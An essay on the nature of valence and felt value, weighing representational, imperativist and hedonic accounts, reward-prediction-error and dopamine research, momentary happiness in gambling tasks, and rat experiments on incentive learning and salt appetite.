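Gruesome road accidents are harder for imperativists to explain. Many people can't help looking, however horrible they find the sight. Carruthers argues that if the horror were an order to have less of the experience, they would automatically look away. An imperativist could reply that curiosity overrides the order. But the horror itself seems to draw their attention, which makes more sense if it marks something worth knowing about.

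The dispute also bears on what moves people to act. If every decision depends on valence, and valence is an order about experiences, then people act only to get or avoid experiences. Carruthers regards this as a form of motivational hedonism. Barlassina avoids this conclusion by denying that every decision depends on valence. He gives the example of typing, during which his brain issues a stream of motor commands that have nothing to do with how he feels. But if people can act without valence, it is unclear why they have it, and Barlassina admits that this still puzzles him. On Carruthers's view, valence gives an animal information about what helps and harms it, which is obviously useful.

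### A test with heat and cold

Martínez and Barlassina propose a test for whether a mental state is a representation or an order. The state is a representation if knowing about it removes more uncertainty about the world than about what the person will do next, an order if the reverse is true, and both if it removes the same amount of each. They think that valence removes a lot of uncertainty about behaviour and very little about the world.

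Their main evidence is a 1976 study by Mower, which compared how pleasant people found various temperatures when their bodies were too cold or too hot. In simplified form, the pattern looks like this:

| | Cool stimulus | Warm stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Body too cold | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
| Body too hot | Pleasant | Unpleasant |

Suppose the four combinations of stimulus (cool or warm) and body temperature (too hot or too cold) are equally common. If we know only that a woman found the stimulus pleasant, it is as likely to have been cool as warm, and her body is as likely to have been too hot as too cold. Her pleasure therefore carries 0 bits of information about either temperature. If she always seeks more of what she finds pleasant, it carries 1 bit about her behaviour, enough to tell us whether she will seek more.

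But her pleasure also carries 1 bit about whether the stimulus will bring her body back towards its normal temperature. Martínez and Barlassina anticipate a reply like this, and object that it makes valence represent an arbitrary-looking disjunction, "cold body and warm stimulus, or hot body and cool stimulus". But the same property can also be described as "brings the body back towards normal", which covers both cases and is a single thing that matters for survival. Once we count this property, pleasure carries as much information about the world as about behaviour, so by their own rule it is both a representation and an order.

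People also disobey their feelings, as the marathon runner does. If the woman acted on her pleasure only 90% of the time, it would carry about 0.53 bits of information about her behaviour. Valence is presumably an imperfect guide to the world too, so the example can't show whether it carries more information about the world or about behaviour. It does show that the heat and cold results don't support imperativism. Carruthers allows that valence might be both a representation and an order, but thinks imperativists have to show that the order is needed.

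### Building values out of valence

Worley accepts much of Carruthers's evidence that valence is central to motivation, but thinks Carruthers has the explanation backwards. He calls it a "wrong-way reduction" to explain valence, which is simple, as a representation of value, which is complicated. He also rejects the hedonic account, because it leaves the brain nothing to compute between feeling and valuing. On his own *constructive account*, many control systems in the brain send out valence signals, and a person's values are the experience of combining them.

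He turns this into a model. In simplified notation, h(x) is a state of the world *x* as a person perceives it, v₁ to vₙ are the responses of *n* control systems, and A is a function that combines the responses into one number. The person likes *x* at least as much as *y* when

A(v₁(h(x)), …, vₙ(h(x))) ≥ A(v₁(h(y)), …, vₙ(h(y)))

If one system responds to a cold pool with −3, another responds to the exercise with +5, and A just adds them, the swimmer's total is +2. Constantin's weighted sum is similar in form, but it combines the values of concepts, whereas Worley combines signals.

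The charge against Carruthers is only partly fair. In *On Valence*, value means adaptive value, which biologists can study without mentioning what anybody cares about. A broken leg would lower an animal's chances of survival even if the animal felt nothing. In that sense, Carruthers explains valence by something simpler. Worley needs something similar, because a system that regulates body temperature must have a target, and the target presumably exists because animals that kept to it did better. The two accounts may describe different stages of one process, in which adaptive value shapes valence and people then construct what they care about from valence.

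Adaptive value is very different from the kind of value that ethics is about. Carruthers writes that positive valence leads people to judge that eating a slice of chocolate cake would be good. People who make this judgment don't mean that eating the cake would help them leave more descendants.

Worley calls his argument a sketch and says his model depends on support from future neuroscience. As he recognises, the model captures what someone values at a single moment. It therefore doesn't explain how a person keeps valuing health through a week of feeling fine. It also treats valence as an input to valuing, but valuing also influences valence.

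### What expectation does to a feeling

Beliefs can change how things feel. Carruthers cites experiments in which people who expected a wine to taste good found it tasted better, and people who expected to smell body odour found a smell worse. Expecting a pain to be mild makes it milder (a *placebo* effect), and expecting it to be severe makes it more severe (a *nocebo* effect). Jumping out of an aeroplane can be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether the jumper believes her parachute works. Carruthers doesn't say how large the experimental effects are, so his examples support the claim that beliefs influence feelings, but not the claim that people can feel whatever they expect to.

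In the 2018 paper he also cites Leknes and colleagues (2013), who found that moderate pain can feel pleasant when it is milder than people expected. Expectation may both change the pain itself and give the sufferer something to compare it with. This would reconcile the finding with the nocebo effect, in which dreading severe pain makes pain worse. A man who has braced himself for agony may find an injection somewhat more painful than he otherwise would, and still feel pleasure that it is milder than he expected.

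Expectation can also slow learning. Suppose an injection would normally feel like −4, but a woman expects −8 and her dread makes it feel like −6. Ignoring any relief she feels, the injection was only 2 points better than she expected, when it would have been 4 without the dread. She has half as much reason to revise her opinion of injections, and she will probably dread the next one too.

All this counts against the idea of a pure given, in the sense of a felt value that no belief has influenced. A woman who expected a dreadful day of flu may have had a worse day because she expected it. If so, her −6 partly reflects her prediction, and when she averages her bad days to work out what health is worth to her, some of the values she averages are already partly constructed.

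A weaker idea of the given is still defensible, on which beliefs can cause a feeling as long as the person doesn't infer the feeling from them. When a patient takes a sugar pill believing it will relieve pain, the belief makes the pain hurt less, without the patient reasoning that it must now be less bad. Immediate value, as the American philosopher C. I. Lewis called it, can therefore have beliefs among its causes and still come as a feeling, like the blame that Hume's onlooker feels once she knows who did what to whom.

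### From feeling bad to being bad

Rawlette and the philosopher Neil Sinhababu make the much stronger claim that people learn a moral fact when they attend to their own pleasures and pains.

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, starts from moral disagreement. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a small part of a happy ending. Sinhababu argues that people disagree about morality so widely that a great many moral beliefs must be false, and that the usual ways of forming them must therefore be unreliable. He thinks one way escapes. In outline:

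1. We should keep only those moral beliefs that come from a reliable process.
2. *Phenomenal introspection*, which is attending to what an experience is like, is reliable.
3. Phenomenal introspection shows that pleasure is good and pain is bad.
4. No other process gives us reliable moral beliefs to start from.
5. So we should believe that pleasure is good, that pain is bad and whatever follows from this, and give up our other moral beliefs.

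Sinhababu calls a version of this the Reliability Argument in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*. Step 2 is fairly safe for pain. Even Eric Schwitzgebel, a prominent sceptic about introspection, concedes that people can reliably tell whether they are in serious pain. For step 3, Sinhababu argues that someone who attends to a pleasure can recognise that it is good, just as someone who attends to the experience of looking at a lemon can recognise that it is bright.

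Sinhababu and Rawlette can't defend step 3 by arguing directly from "I cannot help disliking pain" to "pain is bad". Someone who feels disgust or guilt about sex may likewise be unable to help finding sexual pleasure repellent, and may conclude that it is bad. Sinhababu himself says that this conclusion comes from an unreliable process. Rawlette holds that our feelings about a situation we merely imagine don't determine whether it is good. Both authors therefore need the hurting itself to have a quality of badness that introspection detects.

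Joe Carlsmith thinks that this kind of argument relies on an ambiguity. He imagines a hedonist talking to a nihilist, who believes that nothing is really good or bad. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that people won't be wrong about how it feels. But she takes "feels good" to describe the experience, and she sees no reason to infer that anyone ought to promote it. Massin thinks that pain is bad by its nature, but he agrees that experiencing something as bad doesn't entail that it is bad. The lemon analogy doesn't help either, because everyone agrees that brightness is part of what the experience of yellow is like, while whether goodness is part of pleasure in the same way is the point in dispute.

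Rawlette argues that some qualities of experience are both descriptive and evaluative. She imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist comes to two qualities that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that our concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness get their content from these two qualities, so pain is intrinsically bad by definition.

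G. E. Moore's "open question" argument is the classic objection to definitions like this. If "good" just meant "pleasant", then "Is pleasure good?" would be as empty as "Is pleasure pleasant?", and it doesn't seem to be. Rawlette answers that "good" has several senses, so it can be true in one sense that some pleasures aren't good, because they do harm later. But she thinks it makes no sense to say that unpleasant feelings are intrinsically good in every way.

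That answer works better against Moore than against the nihilist, who says that pain hurts but isn't bad in any way, without claiming that it's good. Most people would call this false, and some would call it monstrous, but it doesn't sound like a contradiction, as Rawlette has to say it is. Carlsmith adds that Rawlette's conclusion would then depend mainly on her definition, because we would learn from introspection only that we were in pain, which the nihilist never doubted.

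Sinhababu suggests, without relying on a definition, that goodness may turn out to be pleasure, just as water turned out to be H₂O. But nobody discovered water's composition by looking at it closely, and Sinhababu accepts that even when two things are identical, a person can know that one is present without being able to tell that the other is. His evidence for the identity is that introspection seems to find goodness in pleasure, which is step 3 again, and that no other source of moral belief is reliable.

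Carlsmith points out that pleasure is part of the natural world, even if it isn't physical. So if goodness is something beyond the natural world, being directly aware of pleasure wouldn't make anyone aware of goodness.

Sinhababu also replies to the worry that evolution gave us moral beliefs because they were useful, whether or not they were true. He argues that creatures that could tell what they were experiencing were more likely to survive, so evolution made introspection accurate, and the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of that accurate process. This is a good reason to trust people about whether they are in pain, but a weaker reason to trust them about whether pain is morally bad, because a creature could have survived just as well by noticing that something hurt and avoiding it.

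Other critics object that pain is bad only because of our attitude to it. Christine Korsgaard observes that lying down or taking a tranquilliser can make a pain less horrible without changing the sensations. Rawlette replies that a *feeling* of badness has faded, as it does in patients on morphine. She argues that this feeling can't be just avoidance of the pain, because people can pull away by reflex without consciously feeling pain. It can't be a plan to avoid the pain, because newborn babies seem to suffer before they can plan. It also can't be just a bodily state, because an injection of adrenaline can lead to a good mood or a bad one, depending on the situation.

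She also draws on the work of Paul Brand, who spent years developing gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people who had lost feeling in their hands and feet to leprosy. The sensors warned patients when they were injuring themselves, but the patients carried on. Brand and his colleagues then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, but the patients preferred to switch it off.

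Brand's experience suggests that felt pain motivates people in a way that neutral information does not. Imperativists could cite it as readily as Rawlette does. The experience doesn't show that the pain was bad in a sense that gave anyone a reason to end it.

What introspection can reveal depends on what valence is. If Carruthers is right, a woman who attends to the pain of a twisted ankle finds that something *seems* bad, chiefly the state of her ankle. If the imperativists are right, she finds a command, which can't be true or false. She finds badness itself only if something like the hedonic account is correct. Rawlette and Sinhababu therefore need that account before introspection can support their conclusion, and introspection doesn't seem able to establish it. Carruthers doubts that introspection can settle even his own dispute with the imperativists.

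Carlsmith is as convinced as most people that pain is bad, but he denies that this conviction has a specially secure source. He gives it the same status as the conviction that it would be wrong to kidnap a physicist and put her, against her stated wishes, in a machine that gave her more pleasure than her real life.

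## Is surprise a felt value too?

Pleasure feels good and pain feels bad, but a surprise can be good, bad or neither. Constantin still includes surprise with them as something whose value people perceive directly. Her reason, from her 2014 essay *Dopamine, Perception, and Values*, concerns how quickly the brain picks out what matters.

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. Constantin thinks a burst of dopamine comes too soon after a stimulus to be simply a good feeling, although popular accounts call dopamine the brain's "reward" chemical. A stimulus that an animal associates with a reward sets off a burst within 70 to 100 milliseconds, before the animal has turned its eyes towards the stimulus and before its visual cortex can tell one image from another. An unexpected sound or an unpredictable flash can also set off a burst, while a reward that the animal expected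 does not.

Constantin draws on neuroscientist Peter Redgrave's hypothesis that the burst works like a timestamp. A rat that gets juice when it presses a lever can more easily learn what produced the juice if its brain marks the moment something new happened. Constantin concludes that this early selection of the surprising, the pleasurable and the painful shapes what a person goes on to notice, feel and think. Because people notice what is important to them, she sees a close match between what is selected and what they value.

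The speed of the signal is a problem for counting surprise as a *felt* value. Constantin writes that the response comes "faster than you can feel at all". A signal that comes before any experience can't be the goodness or badness that seems present in an experience, though it may help to produce one. People also attend to many things without finding them good or bad, such as a door slamming in another room. So her argument gives good reason to think that surprising things get priority, but not that they feel good or bad.

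### How a pleasant event can lower a value

Surprise also changes what people expect next time. In learning theory, a *reward prediction error* is the reward that a learner receives minus the reward it predicted. The learner then corrects its stored value by a fraction of the error, known as the learning rate:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted)

Suppose a woman expects relief worth 5 from an aspirin but feels relief worth only 3. The error is −2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value she has stored for aspirin falls from 5 to 4.8. The relief was pleasant, yet she now values the tablets less than before she took one. If every later tablet also brings relief worth 3, the value falls to 4.62 after the second tablet and about 3.7 after the tenth, and continues toward 3.

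An unpleasant event can raise a value in the same way. If she expects an injection to feel like −8 and it feels like −6, the error is +2, and the stored value of an injection rises to −7.8. She was wrong by 2 points both times, but the errors have opposite signs because the aspirin was worse than she predicted and the injection was better. How surprised she was therefore doesn't determine whether the surprise was good or bad.

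She can also make an error before she feels anything. In *temporal difference learning*, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, the value of a situation includes all the reward that the learner expects to follow from it, with later rewards counting for less. The error is

reward now + discounted value of the next situation − value of the current situation

Suppose the woman has a headache and expects no relief because she thinks there is no aspirin in the house. Then she finds a packet at the back of a drawer. Her reward at that moment is 0, but if she now expects relief worth 5 and the discount is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = +4.5. When the relief arrives as predicted, the error is 0, so all the surprise comes when she finds the packet, before she feels any relief.

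The 4.8 is a number in a model, and people may not store anything like it. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain can often choose without first scoring each option on a single scale. After a disappointing aspirin, the woman might just become slightly less inclined to take another. Hayden and Niv accept that people can work out values when they need to, but doubt that people usually choose this way.

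### What dopamine neurons respond to

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the link between dopamine and prediction errors to a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired more in response to an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. These neurons' firing didn't change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it dropped when an expected reward didn't arrive. This is close to what the formula predicts for the packet in the drawer and the relief that followed.

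Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. Once a rat knows that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light added to the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this *blocking*. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons and the rats learned despite the blocking, so an artificial burst of dopamine can apparently substitute for surprise.

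Neuroscientists have replicated the basic finding many times, but they disagree about whether reward prediction error correctly describes it. Some dopamine neurons respond when experimenters replace one reward with a different one of similar size, although the standard theory predicts no error because the animal has neither gained nor lost anything. Dopamine also supports learning in experiments with no reward at all. Dudhabhate and Costa list several rival proposals, including that dopamine signals how much something stands out, what caused a reward, or errors in predictions about more than value. They expect researchers to either substantially improve the standard theory or abandon it. Constantin's claim about surprise would fit some of these rivals better than it fits the standard theory.

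Another challenge is that the learning rate depends on the time between rewards. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to associate a short tone with sugar water. One group of 19 waited 60 seconds between trials, and another group of 19 waited 600 seconds. The mice with short waits needed 94 trials on average before they began licking at the tone, not counting two that never learned, while the mice with long waits needed 8.8. Since trials with long waits took about ten times as long, both groups learned in roughly the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials with short waits and 3.6 with long waits.

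Burke and colleagues conclude that the learning rate is proportional to the time between rewards. They found similar scaling when mice learned to expect electric shocks. If the same rule held for the woman's headaches, tripling the time between them would raise her learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3, and one disappointing aspirin would reduce the stored value to 4.4. Someone could keep the prediction error and let the learning rate vary this way, but the standard theory doesn't predict this particular rule.

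Burke and colleagues favour a model in which an animal looks backwards when something meaningful happens, such as a reward, and searches its memory for what came before. It then compares how strongly it remembers a cue at the time of a reward with how strongly it remembers that cue in general. On this model, the woman would feel relief and then ask herself whether she had taken an aspirin, instead of taking an aspirin and checking her prediction. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) use the same approach in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*.

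The two sides still disagree about how to interpret individual experiments. Qian and colleagues taught animals that a cue predicted a reward, then gave them extra rewards. The animals' response to the original cue weakened more when the extra rewards came without a cue than when they followed a second cue. Qian and colleagues took this as evidence of forward-looking predictions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* instead proposes that the animals treat the two cues as alike, so each reward that followed the second cue would help preserve what they had learned about the first.

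Dopamine may also have different effects at different times. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Two signals, one decision* (2026), the neuroscientist Christine Constantinople describes rats that show how much they value a reward by how long they will wait for it. When a cue signaled a reward, the rats' dopamine release matched a prediction error. At other points in the task, dopamine release came just before a movement and predicted how vigorous it would be. Her team thinks a second chemical, acetylcholine, may determine which effect dopamine has.

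### Wanting and liking

None of these findings shows how a burst of dopamine feels, if it feels like anything. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes *liking* something, which means getting pleasure from it, from *wanting* it, which means being motivated to obtain it. People usually want what they like, but someone with an addiction may crave a drug as strongly as ever long after it has stopped giving them much pleasure.

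Researchers study liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats, apes and human babies stick out their tongues when they eat tasty food, and they make different faces at bitter tastes. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop feeding themselves, but they still react as if they like sugar when someone puts it in their mouths. Injecting opioid-like drugs into certain small areas deep in the brain can strengthen these reactions. Extra dopamine tends to make animals work harder for a treat without making them react to it with more pleasure.

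Babies born with little or no cortex make the same faces, and so do sleeping people. Berridge therefore writes "liking" in quotation marks when he means a reaction that need not be conscious. The rat experiments show that an animal can have this reaction with very little dopamine, but they can't show directly what the sugar felt like.

Berridge also distinguishes two forms of wanting. A woman who buys aspirin for a headache she expects next week is acting on a belief about the future. The smell of coffee can draw her into a café without any such belief, and Berridge thinks dopamine drives mainly this second form. If he is right, Constantin's fast signal better explains why a surprising thing attracts attention and effort than why it would feel good. Constantin discusses Berridge's theory in her essay and accepts that damage to dopamine neurons weakens motivation but leaves pleasure intact.

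### Happiness in a gambling task

Asking people is a more direct way to find out how surprise feels. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, gave 26 people £20 each and scanned their brains while they made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment.

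They finished with £28.51 on average but were no happier than when they started. Their average happiness rating went from 60 out of 100 to 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who won more money didn't reliably gain more happiness either.

The ratings did follow recent events. The researchers described them with this equation:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

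CR is the sure amount if the person chose it on trial *j*. If they gambled instead, EV is the average payoff of the gamble, and RPE is what they received minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much each of these affects happiness, and w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so winning £1 five trials ago had 8% of the effect of winning £1 just now. The model accounted for about 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings, and prediction errors had more weight than expected payoffs.

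Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern when they displayed people's earnings throughout the task, which makes it less likely that people were just guessing how much they had won. They also tested 18,420 people with a short smartphone version of the task. When they split this group into 92 batches of 200, prediction errors outweighed expected payoffs in all but one.

An independent group, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues, later repeated the experiment with 50 people and registered their main analysis in advance (*Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, 2021). The model accounted for 54% of the variation this time, and prediction errors again outweighed expected payoffs. But when they compared it with eight other models, it was not clearly the best, although it had been in the original study. For 20% of participants, the best model included only outcomes, with no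 expectations or prediction errors.

Suppose someone gambles on getting either nothing or €0.40, with equal chances, so the average payoff is €0.20. The equation, with their average weights, predicts that winning adds about 4.2 points to her happiness on a 100-point scale and that getting nothing takes away about 1.8. She hasn't lost any money, but her happiness falls because she had hoped for more. Accepting a sure €0.15 instead would have added about 2.1 points, with no surprise.

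Participants enjoyed rewards that they knew were coming, such as the sure €0.15. This is a problem for Rutledge and colleagues' conclusion that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, and not how well they are going. Expecting a good outcome also made people happier. In a further experiment, the researchers hid the results of half the gambles, and people were still happier after choosing a gamble with a higher average payoff. When they did see a result, they were less happy with it if they had expected more.

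In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum during the choices and outcomes correlated with how happy people later said they were. This area receives a lot of dopamine. The researchers did not find significant evidence that the events affected the ratings through this activity. But *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* cites a later study by Rutledge in which a drug that raised people's dopamine levels increased the effect of prediction errors on their happiness. So dopamine may influence liking, even if it has more to do with wanting.

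### A value of its own, or a change in other values?

These findings leave three ways to understand surprise. It might be good or bad only through its effect on other values. It might be valuable in itself, as curiosity suggests. Or people might value it because they learn from it.

In the gambling study, an unexpected win raised people's happiness and an unexpected loss lowered it, which favours the view that surprise is not inherently pleasant or unpleasant. Teroni similarly thinks that surprise is positive or negative only because of the feelings connected with it, as a memory can be, and he doubts that neutral surprise is an emotion. However, according to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, studies of perception suggest that people feel good when they predict successfully, even when no reward is at stake. Surprise would then be slightly unpleasant in those tasks.

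The best evidence that surprise, or something close to it, has a value of its own comes from experiments in which animals and people give something up to find things out. In one experiment, thirsty monkeys chose between gambles for water. With some gambles, the monkeys soon saw a cue that revealed whether they had won, while with others the cue revealed nothing and they had to wait. Seeing the result early didn't get them any more water, but they regularly accepted a gamble with less water to see it.

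People do something similar. In another experiment, researchers showed volunteers magic tricks and offered them a gamble. If they won, they could find out how a trick worked, and if they lost, they faced an electric shock. Many were willing to take the risk, although the secret would have no practical use for them.

The monkeys gave up some reward to end their uncertainty sooner. This doesn't show that they wanted to be surprised, because a monkey that has seen the answer is no longer surprised when the water comes. The magic tricks separate the desire for surprise from the desire for an answer more clearly, since people had already been surprised when they decided whether to gamble for an explanation. Both experiments measure wanting rather than liking, so someone may risk a shock to learn how a trick works and then find the answer disappointing.

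Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, provide evidence that learning affects happiness. They asked 75 people to bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The prize for each car was visible and varied at random, but players had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Players could therefore learn about a car's chances from a surprising win, but not from the size of the prize. They considered both the prizes and the cars' chances when choosing, but their happiness followed the error in their estimate of a car's chances much more closely than the error in the amount they expected to win.

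For example, a player who thinks a car has a 30% chance of winning and sees it win has an error of 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. If she thinks it has an 80% chance, the error is only +0.2. The model predicts that the first win will please her more, even if the prize is smaller.

This doesn't quite show that people like surprise *because* it teaches them something. Players were much less happy after losing than after winning, even though a loss can teach them more. If the car with an 80% chance loses, for example, the error is −0.8, and the player has more to learn from that loss than from either of the wins. Players were also less happy in a version where the better car kept changing, with an average rating of 49.5 compared with 55.0, even though they adjusted their estimates about three times as much after each race. They made worse choices in that version too, which may explain some of the difference.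 The players seem to have cared about winning, and in particular about whether their chances of winning were better than they had thought.

The monkeys and the magic tricks are also hard to explain if information is valuable only as a means to something else, because the information was useless. But curiosity may still exist because information is usually worth having. An animal that wants to find things out will learn many things that turn out to be useful, and it would gain little by checking first whether each fact was useful. This explains where curiosity came from without implying that a curious person is thinking about future benefits, since she may just want to know how the trick was done.

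Curiosity therefore has a better claim than surprise to be a felt value like pleasure and pain, although the experiments show that people want to find out, not that finding out feels good. Constantin's weighted sum, f(N) · V, can express the difference. Finding out how a trick works could have its own entry in V, the list of values, because people weigh it against the risk of a shock. Surprise would not need its own entry because it would change existing ones, as it did when the value of a disappointing aspirin fell from 5 to 4.8.

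## Must something be experienced before it can be valued?

The woman who lowered her value for aspirin from 5 to 4.8 had to take a tablet to do it. If people and animals learned values only in this way, nothing could have a value for them until they had tried it. They might even need to try it in the right state, since a drink is worth more to someone who is thirsty. Psychologists have studied this in rats, and two of their best-known results seem to contradict each other.

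### Sugar water for thirsty rats

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment that Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Dawson had run a few years earlier. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. Dickinson and Dawson then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and counted how often they pressed the lever. The rats received no rewards during this test, so their pressing reflected what they already expected of the rewards.

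Sugar water is more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, but thirsty rats pressed more for sugar water only if they had already consumed both rewards while thirsty. Rats without that experience pressed just as much for pellets. A rat has to learn what something is worth in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state, which Dickinson and Dawson called *incentive learning*.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether the same holds when a rat becomes less thirsty. For six days, 32 rats alternated between 22.5 hours without water and free access to it. Half tried a flavoured sugary or starchy drink on their thirsty days, and half on the other days. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Finally, the experimenters let half of each group drink as much water as they wanted, then gave every rat 30 minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. The table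 shows each group's presses as a percentage of those in its last training session.

| | Thirsty at the test | Not thirsty at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried the drink when thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Had tried the drink when not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

A rat that has just had plenty of water has less use for the drink, but only the rats that had tried it when they weren't thirsty slowed their pressing. Rats that had drunk it only when thirsty kept pressing as before. The first group's figure of 40% differed reliably from the other three groups combined. The differences among those three, even between 107% and 53%, could be due to chance. Each group had only eight rats, and they varied a lot.

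When the lever delivered the drink again, rats with free water pressed less than thirsty rats, relative to their training, however they had first encountered the drink. So the drink was worth less to them, although half of them hadn't known this beforehand. In a further experiment with 36 rats, two drinks and two actions, the rats cut back mainly on the action that had earned the drink they had tried when not thirsty. This suggests they connected each action with its own drink, rather than just losing interest in the whole box. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found the same need for experience when they made hungry rats less hungry.

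### A salt spray that rats had only ever hated

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, got what looks like the opposite result. They fitted each of 12 rats with a tube that squirted liquid into its mouth. One metal lever came out of the wall with a sound before each squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came out before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by no liquid. The rats didn't have to do anything to get either liquid. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

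After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage. As far as anyone knew, the rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the salt lever came out but no salt followed. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. One rat was there before the lever had emerged. They hadn't yet tasted salt in their new condition, so they can't have learned that it had become pleasant.

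They didn't become keener on levers in general. Their interest in the sugar lever stayed the same, and they still ignored the third one. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, they lost most of their interest in the salt lever. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes similar results from earlier work, in which rats short of salt sought out a bitter or sour flavour that had once been mixed with salt.

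Robinson and Berridge explain the reversal with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later rewards, it says that

value of the cue now = learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) stands for the body's current state. In the state in which the rat learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stands. Suppose the learned value of the salt lever is −4. If the shortage of salt raises κ to 400, its natural logarithm is about 6, and the lever is now worth about +2. Simply multiplying −4 by 400 would have made the lever far more repulsive.

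The equation is an incomplete explanation because it doesn't specify which cues the shortage should affect. A lever that came before an electric shock might also have a learned value of −4, but a shortage of salt shouldn't make that lever attractive. A rat that stored only a number for each lever couldn't tell the two apart, so it must also remember which lever predicts salt. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and think the rats used a memory of the taste to work out a new value at that moment.

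### Dickinson's watermelon

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine concluded from the experiments on incentive learning that pleasure and displeasure act as an interface between the systems that plan actions and the systems that register bodily needs. Kringelbach and Berridge (2010) summarise the argument in *Pleasures of the Brain*, the volume they edited. On this view, the systems need an interface because they work in such different terms. Thirst makes sugar water pleasant to drink, the rat feels the pleasure, and from then on it can treat sugar water as a goal when thirsty. Until it has felt that pleasure, its thirst cannot raise the value of the goal.

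Dickinson illustrates this with a holiday in Sicily. One afternoon he ate watermelon, and that evening he drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went out to look for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit on the stalls, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged. His body had acquired an aversion overnight, but it didn't affect his plans until he encountered watermelon again.

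Balleine and Dickinson had found much the same thing in rats in 1991, in an experiment that the philosopher Stephen Butterfill describes in his lecture slides *Two Kinds of Motivational State*. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar water, and the experimenters later made them ill. Rats that became ill immediately acquired an aversion to the sugar water, while those that became ill after a delay did not. The experimenters then gave each rat either sugar water or plain water before returning it to the lever. Rats pressed less only if they had both acquired the aversion and then tasted the sugar water again.

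In Balleine's experiments on hunger, a rat had to press a lever and then push open a flap to get a pellet. Rats that had only ever eaten the pellets when hungry still pressed the lever often when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap. Rats that had only eaten them when full pressed the lever little when they were hungry, but they opened the flap often. We would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which rats wanted food depending on whether we judged by the lever or the flap.

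In *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), Dickinson and Balleine account for this by separating two processes. A cue associated with food or drink can motivate an animal according to its present needs, even if the animal has never had that food or drink while in need. But when the animal acts because it knows what the action will bring, it relies on a value it has to learn by experience. The salt lever was a cue that the rats didn't have to press, so their sudden interest in it fits this division. However, it isn't obvious why opening a flap should belong with cues and pressing a lever with actions, since the rat has to do both to get its pellet.

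### Byrnes's reconciliation

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the algorithms behind motivation, proposes that what matters is how close the outcome seems. His explanation has four parts:

1. A learned predictor estimates how good a course of action is from how similar ones turned out before. (Byrnes calls what it predicts "valence", but he means something nearer to motivation than to pleasure.)
2. Other learned predictors anticipate particular bodily events, such as a salty taste or a wave of nausea.
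3. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these bodily predictions with the state of the body. One of them in effect contains the rule "if salt is short, salt is good".
4. Bodily predictions fade quickly when there are delays, distractions or extra steps before the outcome. Predictions of value fade much more slowly.

In the salt study, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the spray came as it withdrew. The rats therefore strongly predicted salt whenever they saw the lever. The prediction was the same before and after the injections, but the innate circuits responded to it differently once the body was short of salt.

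A thirsty rat considering the other kind of lever has to press it, walk to the opening and push the flap before it can drink. Its prediction of drinking is too weak for the innate circuits to respond to, so the rat has to rely on its learned estimate of value. If it has only had sugar water when hungry, its predictor hasn't learned that sugar water is especially good for thirst.

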